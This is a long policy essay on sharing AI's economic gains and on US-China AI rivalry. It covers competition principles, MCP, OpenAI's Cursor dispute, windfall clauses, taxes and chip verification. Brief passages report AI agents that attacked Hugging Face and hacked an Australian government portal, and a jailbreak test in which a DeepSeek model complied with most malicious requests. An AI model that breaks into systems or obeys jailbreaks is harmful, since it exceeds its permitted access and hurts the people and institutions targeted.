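Competition authorities have tried to prevent that. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published principles for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. It proposed seven in 2023 and reduced them to six in April 2024:

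- **Access:** developers can keep getting the inputs they need, such as computing power and data.
- **Diversity:** different business models and types of model, including open and closed ones, survive.
- **Choice:** customers can decide how to use models and can switch between them.
- **Fair dealing:** companies don't shut out rivals, for example by favouring their own products or tying one product to another.
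- **Transparency:** customers know the risks and limitations of what they buy.
- **Accountability:** developers and the companies that deploy their models answer for the results.

The CMA was particularly worried about a web of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. A cloud company may sell computing power to a developer, own part of that developer and compete with it at the same time. The cloud company could then favour its own models without breaking any contract.

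The principles are not legally binding on their own, but since January 2025 the CMA has been able to impose rules of conduct on companies it designates as having lasting power in a digital market. It designated Google in search that October but left out Google's Gemini assistant, so a leading AI assistant was not yet subject to binding rules of this kind.

In July 2024 the heads of the CMA, the European Commission's competition arm, the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division issued a joint statement on competition in AI. They endorsed fair dealing, choice and interoperability (the ability of different companies' products to work together). They also promised to closely examine any claim that interoperability would harm privacy or security, since a dominant company can make such claims to keep rivals out.

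The statement created no new powers, and each authority remained free to decide its own cases. By the end of January 2025, three of the four signatories had left office, including Khan and Kanter. The statement's ideas have lasted better than the joint effort. In December 2025, for example, the European Commission began investigating whether Meta was unfairly keeping other companies' AI assistants off WhatsApp. That case required a regulator with the power to act, but it did not require an agreement between Meta and its rivals.

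### A shared plug

Interoperability requires some cooperation between competitors. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for AI applications to connect to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's database. With 5 applications and 20 tools, programmers would have to write 100 connectors if each pair needed its own, but only 25 if they all supported one protocol, one for each application and tool.

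OpenAI adopted MCP, the protocol of its rival Anthropic, in March 2025, and Google soon followed. That December, Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software. A neutral foundation gives competitors that build products around a protocol some assurance that no single company will change it to suit itself.

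MCP resembles the USB connector in Askell's account. A company that abandoned MCP would mostly hurt itself by losing access to tools that work with everyone else's products, so nobody has to inspect or fine these companies to keep them using it. But a shared protocol can also spread a security weakness, so companies still have to protect their own systems.

Rules can be interoperable too. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, use the term for deliberate consistency between countries' rules, which can make it easier for new companies to enter a market. If a set of safety tests costs $20 million, a small developer with annual sales of $100 million could pay $60 million in three countries that each require their own tests, but only $20 million if all three accept the same ones. Google's philanthropic arm funded the report, and large companies would also save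 money, but the saving matters most to a company that can barely afford the first set of tests.

MCP makes it easier to connect a model to a customer's tools, but it doesn't require any developer to supply the model. In August 2026 OpenAI decided to stop supplying one of its best-known customers.

### When a supplier cuts off a rival

Cursor is a popular tool for writing software, and its users can choose among models from several developers. Shah and Kalia (2026) reported that SpaceX agreed in June to buy Anysphere, the startup behind Cursor, for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August. SpaceX wanted a coding agent to compete with products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years before SpaceX, a rival, bought it.

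On 28 August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide its next model, Astra. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that OpenAI could not trust Musk's companies to keep to its terms. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now also part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI added that xAI's terms were similar to its own. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for.

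These reasons are fairly specific, and one of them rests on Musk's own testimony. A company that owns a coding tool may also be well placed to distill the models that run inside it. But OpenAI also had an obvious commercial motive, since Codex competes with Cursor. *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, describes the decision as turning access to models into "a competitive instrument". It also points out that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying for their own access, so the cutoff was less complete than it sounded.

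Anthropic did this before OpenAI. In June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than five days' notice, compared with two and a half months for Cursor. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

OpenAI then changed its mind and extended the supply when the deadline arrived. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor as Grok Build. Grok Build would keep OpenAI's models and also get Astra, with stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

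Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports unconfirmed guesses by the technology site TechCrunch about why OpenAI reversed course. OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before its stock market listing, and SpaceX may have wanted to keep popular models in a product that had cost it $60 billion. SpaceX may also want OpenAI as a big customer for its data centres.

The new agreement suggests that a better contract could address OpenAI's concerns without cutting Cursor off. But SpaceX may have accepted the stronger protections only because OpenAI had threatened to leave. Either way, the two rivals settled the matter without a common rule. A small startup with nothing to offer in return might not have got the same result, and a startup that fears losing its supplier may avoid competing with it.

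The law gives such a startup little help. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) notes that European rules on switching cloud providers protect customers who leave a provider but not those whose provider cuts them off. In the United States, a company can generally refuse to deal with a rival. The Supreme Court applied a narrow exception in 1985 to a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado. The company had ended a joint lift ticket with the owner of the fourth mountain and then refused to sell that owner tickets even at full price. But Cursor could also offer Claude and other models, so OpenAI hardly had comparable market power.

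A government could require large model suppliers to give customers a minimum period of notice before ending a contract, to publish their grounds for ending one, and to let an independent body decide whether a customer has broken the terms. The suppliers should not settle these rules among themselves, because agreeing on which customers to serve would come close to organising a boycott.

### Sharing a windfall

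Low prices don't guarantee that people can live well. If someone loses her job to an AI system, its low price does little to help her. Competition may also fail to keep prices low, and then the winning company could earn enormous profits.

The windfall clause is a plan for that possibility. In it, a company promises in advance to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, measure a company's annual profit before tax against the output of the whole world. They suggest these brackets as an illustration:

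| Part of the company's profit, as a share of world output | Share it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax brackets, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so a company always keeps more if it earns more. The payments at the 1% rate are deliberately small. They would get the company used to paying and make it harder for the company to argue in court later that it never meant the promise seriously.

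World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year, going by the International Monetary Fund's estimates. Suppose a company earns 2% of that, or $2.4 trillion. It would owe:

- nothing on the first $120 billion
- 1% of the next $1.08 trillion, or $10.8 billion
- 20% of the remaining $1.2 trillion, or $240 billion

The total is $250.8 billion, about 10% of its profit.

The 20% rate would begin at a profit of $1.2 trillion, and no company has earned anything close to that. In 2020 only the oil company Saudi Aramco made enough to reach the 1% bracket. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $132 billion after tax in 2025, which would put it in that bracket too, but it would owe only a few hundred million dollars.

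O'Keefe and colleagues don't settle who should receive the money. They want it to do as much good as possible, under rules that stop a few insiders from controlling it and give the public a voice. They mention elected decision-makers and a right for individuals to challenge spending in court. The arrangement would also have to be acceptable enough for the companies to sign. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has been researching a related idea, the Windfall Trust, a fund in which everyone on earth would have a share.

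The choice of recipients greatly affects how much each person gets. Dividing $250.8 billion equally among everyone alive would give each person about $30 a year. If the money went only to the roughly 800 million people who live on less than $3 a day, each would get more than $300, over a quarter of a yearly income at that poverty line.

A windfall clause would share money but leave the company in control of its technology, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. It would therefore not address Gomez's worry about a few companies making decisions for everyone.

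### Whether the promise would calm the race

A windfall clause might also make AI development safer. In Armstrong's model, a team takes risks partly because it hates to see a rival win. If the winner has to give part of its prize to causes the loser also values, losing is less bad, and a team has less reason to cut safety.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added this to the model. When both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, *e*. With a windfall clause, it becomes

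*s = lead / (λ·e)*, where *λ = (1 − τ) / (1 − τ·d)*

Here *τ* is the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and *d* is how much the teams dislike the donations. The value of *d* is 0 if they value the donated money as much as winning it themselves and 1 if they consider the donations as bad as a disaster.

The leader in the earlier example is 0.3 ahead with an enmity of 1, so it runs a 70% chance of disaster. If the teams promise half of the prize to causes they like fairly well (*d* = 0.2), then *λ* is about 0.56, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.54, and the chance of disaster falls to 46%. The leader's average payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.49, even though it gives half the prize away, because it is much more likely to have a prize at all. Its rival's payoff rises from 0 to 0.22.

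Bova and colleagues find that companies have the most to gain from signing when the race is most dangerous, and that they would rarely want to back out after learning who is ahead. These findings are encouraging, but they depend on a large promise. In the worked example with world output, the company gives away only about 10% of its profit. At that level (*τ* = 0.1), the chance of disaster in the model falls only from 70% to 67%. If the companies care nothing for the causes (*d* = 1), the clause has no effect on safety however much they promise. The model also assumes, like Armstrong's, that precautions slow a company down.

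To get everyone to sign, Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only if every competitor joins. No company then has to worry about giving away money while its rivals keep theirs. But the clause also gives each company a veto, and a company that expects to win easily might use it.

### A promise made before the money exists

A company gives up little by promising money that it will probably never earn. If it sees a 1% chance of owing $250.8 billion in 20 years and discounts the future by 10% a year, the promise costs it about $370 million today. That is small for a company worth hundreds of billions, and the goodwill it gains from customers and staff might be worth more.

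O'Keefe and colleagues consider this low cost an advantage, partly for legal reasons. Directors of a company registered in Delaware, as many large American companies are, may give reasonable amounts to charity if doing so benefits the company. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the directors made it, even if an eventual gift of $250 billion might look unreasonable. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year, and he later gained over $5.3 billion from the options.

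The promise gets more expensive as the profits come closer. If the same company sees a 20% chance of owing the money in five years, the cost today is about $31 billion. Companies should therefore sign early, before any of them has a clear prospect of winning, although an early signature is also the weakest evidence that a company will pay.

OpenAI's history gives some reason for doubt. When it began taking outside investment in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that was to go to its nonprofit. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, as very large profits became easier to imagine, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the company's shares instead. That stake is worth a great deal, but it gives the nonprofit a share of the profits rather than everything above a cap.

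A company's promises last better when an outsider can enforce them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions from OpenAI before allowing its restructuring. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission in decisions about safety and security. A windfall clause would similarly need a recipient with the right to sue. Even then, a company that earned more than 1% of world output would be hard to beat in court.

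A signatory could also try to move its profits into a subsidiary or sell its technology to a company that hasn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of subsidiaries and the proceeds of any sale. They are more concerned that investors might prefer companies that haven't signed, because those companies can offer higher returns. The most responsible companies would then find it harder to raise money. They suggest paying recipients in shares that rank behind those of new investors, but admit that the clause may not be worth pursuing if the problem is unavoidable. Cooperation between rivals would help here, because investors couldn't avoid the promise if every leading company made it.

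### Taxes and income support

A tax avoids much of this trouble. It applies to every company in a country, whether or not they trust one another, and companies can't cancel it when the profits arrive. The current US federal rate is 21%. If the United States managed to tax all of the company's $2.4 trillion in profit, the company could owe about $504 billion, twice as much as under the windfall clause.

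AI companies have proposed taxes that they would have to pay. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that if AI permanently reduces the demand for human work, governments could fund a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would give everyone investments. For people who have to take a lower-paid job, he suggests wage insurance. A worker whose salary falls from $80,000 to $50,000 might receive the $30,000 difference for a while.

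OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, similarly suggested moving taxes from wages towards capital. It also proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI produces.

Companies risk little by proposing taxes that Congress is unlikely to pass soon, and Amodei's essay doesn't name a rate. But the proposals at least go against the companies' financial interest, unlike their requests for common standards that would also slow their rivals.

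Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly three-fifths of federal revenue in 2025. Amodei expects rapid growth to make this affordable, but the money won't be there if AI eliminates jobs without producing that growth. Capital accounts can start smaller. The US government is already putting $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 7% a year, that becomes about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, which would help but wouldn't replace a salary.

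A public fund could also weaken competition if it owned large stakes in all the leading AI companies. It would lose money whenever they undercut one another, so it would have less reason to want low prices. O'Keefe and colleagues note that a fund with stakes in several rivals could attract antitrust scrutiny. A fund that held small stakes across the whole economy would mostly avoid the problem.

Taxing companies doesn't require their agreement, but governments may have to agree with each other because multinationals can move profits to countries with lower rates. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%. Four years later, the G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the agreement's main rules. Since most of the leading AI companies are American, the United States will decide the main tax on their profits.

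The US government would probably spend most of that money on Americans, so the best argument for having a windfall clause alongside taxes is that companies could direct their donations to people in countries with no AI company to tax. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause, but not a badly designed national one.

### Computing power and models for poorer countries

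*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis and colleagues at GovAI, distinguishes sharing the money that AI earns from sharing access to AI systems and the resources needed to build them. Computing power is especially scarce. Researchers at the University of Oxford found in 2025 that the major cloud companies had data centres with specialised AI chips in only about 30 countries.

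In February 2026 the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries build skills, data and affordable computing power. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs roughly $50 billion, so the whole fund would pay for about 6% of one. The fund couldn't produce a frontier developer, but it could help universities and hospitals adapt existing models to local languages and diseases. Governments can also provide affordable computing power themselves, as India does by renting tens of thousands of AI chips to startups and researchers at a subsidised price of less than a dollar an hour.

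Amodei wants democracies to share chips within a coalition and deny them to adversaries. The coalition would spread AI's economic benefits among its members and help bring them to developing countries. If its members accepted the same tests for medicines, for instance, a drug discovered with AI could reach patients in all of them sooner. Such sharing could give poorer countries more than they could negotiate alone, but Amodei also wants membership to be attractive and staying outside to carry disadvantages. To get the medicines it needs, a country might have to take sides in a contest between great powers.

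Sharing can also spread danger. A developer that hosts its own model can block a user who tries to plan an attack, but criminals and hostile governments can download an open-weight model as easily as a clinic can, and remove its safeguards. This is a reason to choose the form of sharing carefully. Cheap access to a hosted model would give a clinic most of what it needs, but the clinic would depend on a foreign company that could raise the price or cut it off, as OpenAI nearly did to Cursor. Sharing computing power gives a country more independence, but somebody has to check that the chips don't end up elsewhere. Publishing a model's parameters gives the most independence and is the hardest to undo, so it best suits models that have passed serious tests for dangerous abilities.

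### Which kinds of sharing need rivals to cooperate

Governments could distribute much of the gains themselves, so the claim that gains stay with a few unless rivals cooperate is too broad. If governments failed to do this, it would be a political problem that no agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic could fix.

| Way to spread the gains | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Lower prices and more choice | Rivals, by competing, with competition authorities to keep the market open |
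| Shared technical protocols | Rivals, by voluntary agreement |
| Fair notice before a supplier cuts off a customer | A government |
| Taxes, capital accounts and income support | One government, though tax avoidance may require several |
| Donations from a windfall | One company for the money, but all the leading ones to calm the race |
| Computing power for poorer countries | Governments and donors |

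Cooperation between rivals matters more when a model is too dangerous to publish. If four developers keep the parameters of such models private and a fifth publishes its own, the four achieve little by holding back. A common rule against publishing such models would need a shared test and threshold, and it would have to bind the developer that gains most from publishing. Many of the strongest open-weight developers are now in China, so a rule made by American companies or Congress alone would not bind them.

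## Whether foreign rivals must be bound too

The limited reach of American law is a problem beyond open-weight models. President Trump and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised him on AI, object that a floor binding only one country's developers unfairly handicaps them. Sacks warned in June 2025 that regulating American AI too tightly could cede the market to China. The next month he co-signed the introduction to *America's AI Action Plan*, which argued that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. On 20 November 2026 Trump repeated his view that "whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.

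A government acting alone can partly fix unequal rules between domestic and foreign developers. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. An American law could do the same, so that American and foreign companies would face the same rules when competing for American customers. American companies would still be at a disadvantage in other countries' markets, and the United States might be at a disadvantage in military and intelligence uses of AI.

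If a domestic rule is unfair because it doesn't bind China, a rule that binds both countries would be fairer, but Trump also rejects that remedy. He told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports. He could answer that China would sign such a rule and then cheat, in which case the dispute is about how to verify compliance.

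### Four premises

The objection depends on four claims:

1. The foreign rival is close behind.
2. It will not restrain itself.
3. The floor costs a lot of speed.
4. Falling behind is worse than the risk that the floor avoids.

China seems to be fairly close behind the US. Sacks put the gap at three to six months in 2025, compared with Epoch AI's average of seven. It is less clear that China can keep up this pace. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, though he said this while defending his government's chip policy. The latest US restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). Alibaba is training its next flagship model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. If American developers slowed down, Chinese ones might too,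 because they would have less to distill, but it is unclear by how much.

China already places some restraints on its AI developers, so the claim that it won't restrain itself is too simple. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, writes that China has introduced the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations over the past four years. Developers must register and test their models, and experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards.

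China's early AI rules were mainly meant to control information online. Later ones cover the labelling of AI-generated content, companion chatbots and, increasingly, agents. A model that passes a test for forbidden political content can still help a criminal. In 2025, when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The centre isn't neutral, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. However, anyone can download the DeepSeek model and repeat the test.

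How much a floor slows developers depends on what it requires. Publishing a safety framework or reporting an accident takes staff time but need not delay a model. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead if China carried on at full speed. Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply to each major new model, so the delays could add up. If every wait delayed the next model by its full length, the lead would be used up in 15 generations with 14-day waits, or in the third with 90-day waits. The real loss should be smaller, because developers could keep working with their older models during each wait.

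Sheehan says China regulated AI without dramatically slowing innovation. That is encouraging, but nobody can observe how fast Chinese companies would have advanced without the rules, and the rules set no limit on the pace of development.

The hardest premise to test is that falling behind is worse than the risk. Bessent argues that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This makes sense for attacks by a foreign government, because the side with the better model can find and fix its own weaknesses first, but it makes less sense for accidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were American, and OpenAI's agents also hacked into an Australian government portal, so a bigger lead over China would not have prevented either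 incident.

A simple comparison shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a floor lowers the chance of a catastrophe caused by American AI by *x* percentage points, but raises the chance that China overtakes the United States by *y* points. If a catastrophe would do harm *C* and being overtaken would do harm *L*, the floor is worth having when

*x·C > y·L*

For example, if a catastrophe would be five times as bad as being overtaken, and the floor lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points, the floor is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of being overtaken by more than 10 points. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe, or that Chinese dominance would be almost as bad as a catastrophe, will reach the opposite conclusion.

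The objection is therefore a strong argument against a long slowdown by the United States alone, but a weak one against disclosure, testing and incident reporting, which slow development only a little.

### Is it a stag hunt?

If both countries would prefer to be careful together, the objection points to a lack of trust rather than a conflict of interests. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) makes this case by comparing the situation to a stag hunt, a game based on a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only by all working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who trusts the others prefers to hunt the stag, because his share is worth more than a rabbit. If he expects them to wander off, he is better off going after a rabbit too.

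In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defecting is always the better choice. A hunter would do better to leave for the rabbit even if he were certain the others would stay. Babic and Wong contrast the stag hunt with a third game, often called chicken, in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. Each wants to keep going if the other will swerve, but to swerve if the other won't.

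The payoffs from the earlier game between two companies can illustrate all three:

| Game | Both careful | Careful alone | Careless alone | Both careless | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | Careless, whatever the rival does |
| Stag hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | The same as the rival |
| Chicken | 4 | 0 | 5 | −1 | The opposite of the rival |

The stag hunt differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in the payoff from being careless while the other side is careful. US–China competition is therefore a stag hunt only if each government would rather both be careful than race ahead while the other holds back.

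Babic and Wong think so, partly because one country's use of a model doesn't stop another from using it. Anyone can run DeepSeek's models, for instance. They add that selling chips to China gives the United States influence over a country that depends on its technology. A breakdown in communication could lead each side to overestimate the threat from the other and use AI recklessly in a conflict. In their account, the "stag", or reward for cooperating, is avoiding such mistakes and gaining from trade.

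Their argument from the nature of AI models is weak. They write that some economists apply the term "stag hunt" to resources that people can share but owners can withhold. But which game two countries are playing depends on the payoffs, which don't follow from whether a model can be shared. Two armies can run the same model, yet each would like a better one than its enemy's. Only one side can be ahead, and if being ahead matters most, as Trump's remark suggests, each side gains by racing while the other waits.

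The argument from mistakes is better because neither government wants a software error to start a war. The two countries may be playing a stag hunt over accidents and a prisoner's dilemma over capabilities. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. Bessent describes US policy in similar terms.

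Even in a stag hunt with the payoffs in the table, a government does better by being careful only if the chance that its rival will be careful too exceeds 2/3, the same threshold as in the game between companies. If being careful alone were much more dangerous, with a payoff of −4 instead of 0, that chance would have to exceed 6/7, or about 86%. Governments that fear military defeat will therefore want better evidence about each other than companies that fear losing customers do.

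### Are export controls unfair competition?

The Chinese government has its own complaint about unequal rules. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department also moved to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through data centres in third countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that companies now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but that the rule exempts those headquartered in the United States.

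China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. On 4 December, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "the abuse of export controls" and warned against a "technological iron curtain", Anews reports. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said the United States needed to take concrete steps to address the negative factors it had introduced, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

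The Chinese complaint would be hard to answer if AI were an ordinary market, because the controls treat companies differently by nationality and hold a competitor back instead of improving anyone's product. The US replies that AI is not an ordinary market, because chips can serve an army or a team of hackers as well as a business, and no principle of fair play requires a government to equip a possible enemy.

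That reply justifies controls aimed at security, but US policy has mixed security with commerce. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received 25% of the price. The fee does not make the chip any safer for China to have. Bessent calls the H200 a second-tier chip, so selling it may still leave the United States with a lead, and he thinks that lead is a matter of security. If so, almost any measure that slows Chinese AI companies counts as defence, which is what worries the Chinese government.

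China uses export controls too. In October 2025 it imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need, but it later shelved the restrictions under a trade truce. It has also proposed controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained with sensitive data. China therefore accepts export controls in principle but objects to how the United States uses them.

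US companies and officials also accuse Chinese buyers of breaking the rules. Sacks doubted in 2025 that anyone could easily smuggle AI chips, because they come in server racks that weigh about two tons. But on 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told Congress he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips. Smuggling fails the test of clean means even if the law it evades is unfair.

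The controls both help and hinder cooperation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. But Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that safety talks had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said the Chinese government could see officials in Washington fighting over the issue and didn't know whom to talk to.

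Sheehan argues that the United States should not offer China chips in exchange for safety commitments, because making advanced AI safe takes sustained effort that a government won't put into a half-hearted concession. He is probably right about research and testing. A promise that the United States could check, such as one not to publish certain models, would depend less on China's enthusiasm. But offering Nvidia's H200 chips may not persuade China to concede much, since Bessent says it has ordered few of them.

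### What the two governments have agreed

At a Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI between their governments. Officials held the first one in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led it.

Later that month, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. Both governments said the purpose of the dialogue was to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government called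 it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and promised one "in November 2026". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese announcement used "AI". These differences matter little in practice, but they show that the two governments had settled the terms only loosely.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two countries had confirmed their next dialogue for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that discussion does not replace the need for officials to compare tests.

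Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In the official Chinese account, Xi said only that AI should always remain under human control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He also said that China's army wants to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. A person who has ten seconds to approve a machine's plan has little control over the decision, despite being involved in it.

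The incident channel also lacks important details. In The Straits Times, the investor Stephen Wu asks what counts as an incident and "who sits at each end". The researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that if American AI agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack. A useful message would have to include technical evidence, such as records of what the agents did, which a government might be reluctant to give a rival.

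The two countries also disagree about global rules. Guo Jiakun said in September that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, though it will keep talking to the United States directly, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump opposes global regulation, but told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules, CNA reports.

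### Safety in parallel

Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer for its own security, regardless of what the other does. The two countries would share some methods, such as tests of whether a model can design new pathogens or escape human control.

Knowing how to test for a dangerous ability can help someone build it, so Sheehan would share only methods that improve safety much more than capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to adopt it.

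The talks would also show each side what the other is doing. Without that information, leaders will assume that the other country is racing ahead and ignoring safety. Sheehan doesn't expect American officials to trust Chinese promises, but he thinks that a long technical discussion often reveals whether the other side has seriously studied a danger, and that this helps predict what it will do.

Parallel safety could be enough in a stag hunt, where a country is careless mainly because it expects its rival to be careless. It would help much less in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that learns its rival is careful would still gain by racing. It therefore suits precautions that each government wants anyway, such as stopping criminals from using AI to make biological weapons. It won't produce a joint slowdown if each government thinks it would gain by continuing alone. Sheehan admits that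 his approach may not be enough.

### What each side could check today

Published models are the easiest to check. American researchers can download and test a Chinese open-weight model without asking anyone, and Chinese researchers can do the same with American ones. These tests don't reveal what a developer has built and kept private.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. Satellite images show their buildings, cooling equipment and power supply, and analysts can use these to estimate how much computing a site could do. But the images don't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

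A server can check a chip's approximate location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Nvidia developed optional software for this in 2025. It could expose smuggled chips if owners had to use it. But Chinese developers are moving to Chinese chips, and American companies can't equip those with such software or count them through their own sales records. Export controls may therefore slow China's progress while making it harder to monitor.

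Checking how fast a country is advancing would require access to its computers. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Developers would keep records of each training run, and inspectors would check that the snapshots from a sample of chips matched those records. If a developer secretly used 10% of its chips for a forbidden project, inspectors who examined 50 chips at random would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one chip used for that project. But inspectors would have to know about all the developer's chips. No country runs such a system today.

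Countries that deeply distrust each other can still agree to inspections. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors outside each other's missile factories. Computations are harder to count than missiles, though, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has offered to let the other's inspectors into its data centres. Their promise to keep humans in charge of military AI would be even harder to check, because an outsider can't tell whether a human or a machine chose a target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

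A ban on publishing dangerous models would be much easier to verify than a limit on the pace of development, because anyone can see when a model is available to download. But either government would discover a violation only after the model had been released.
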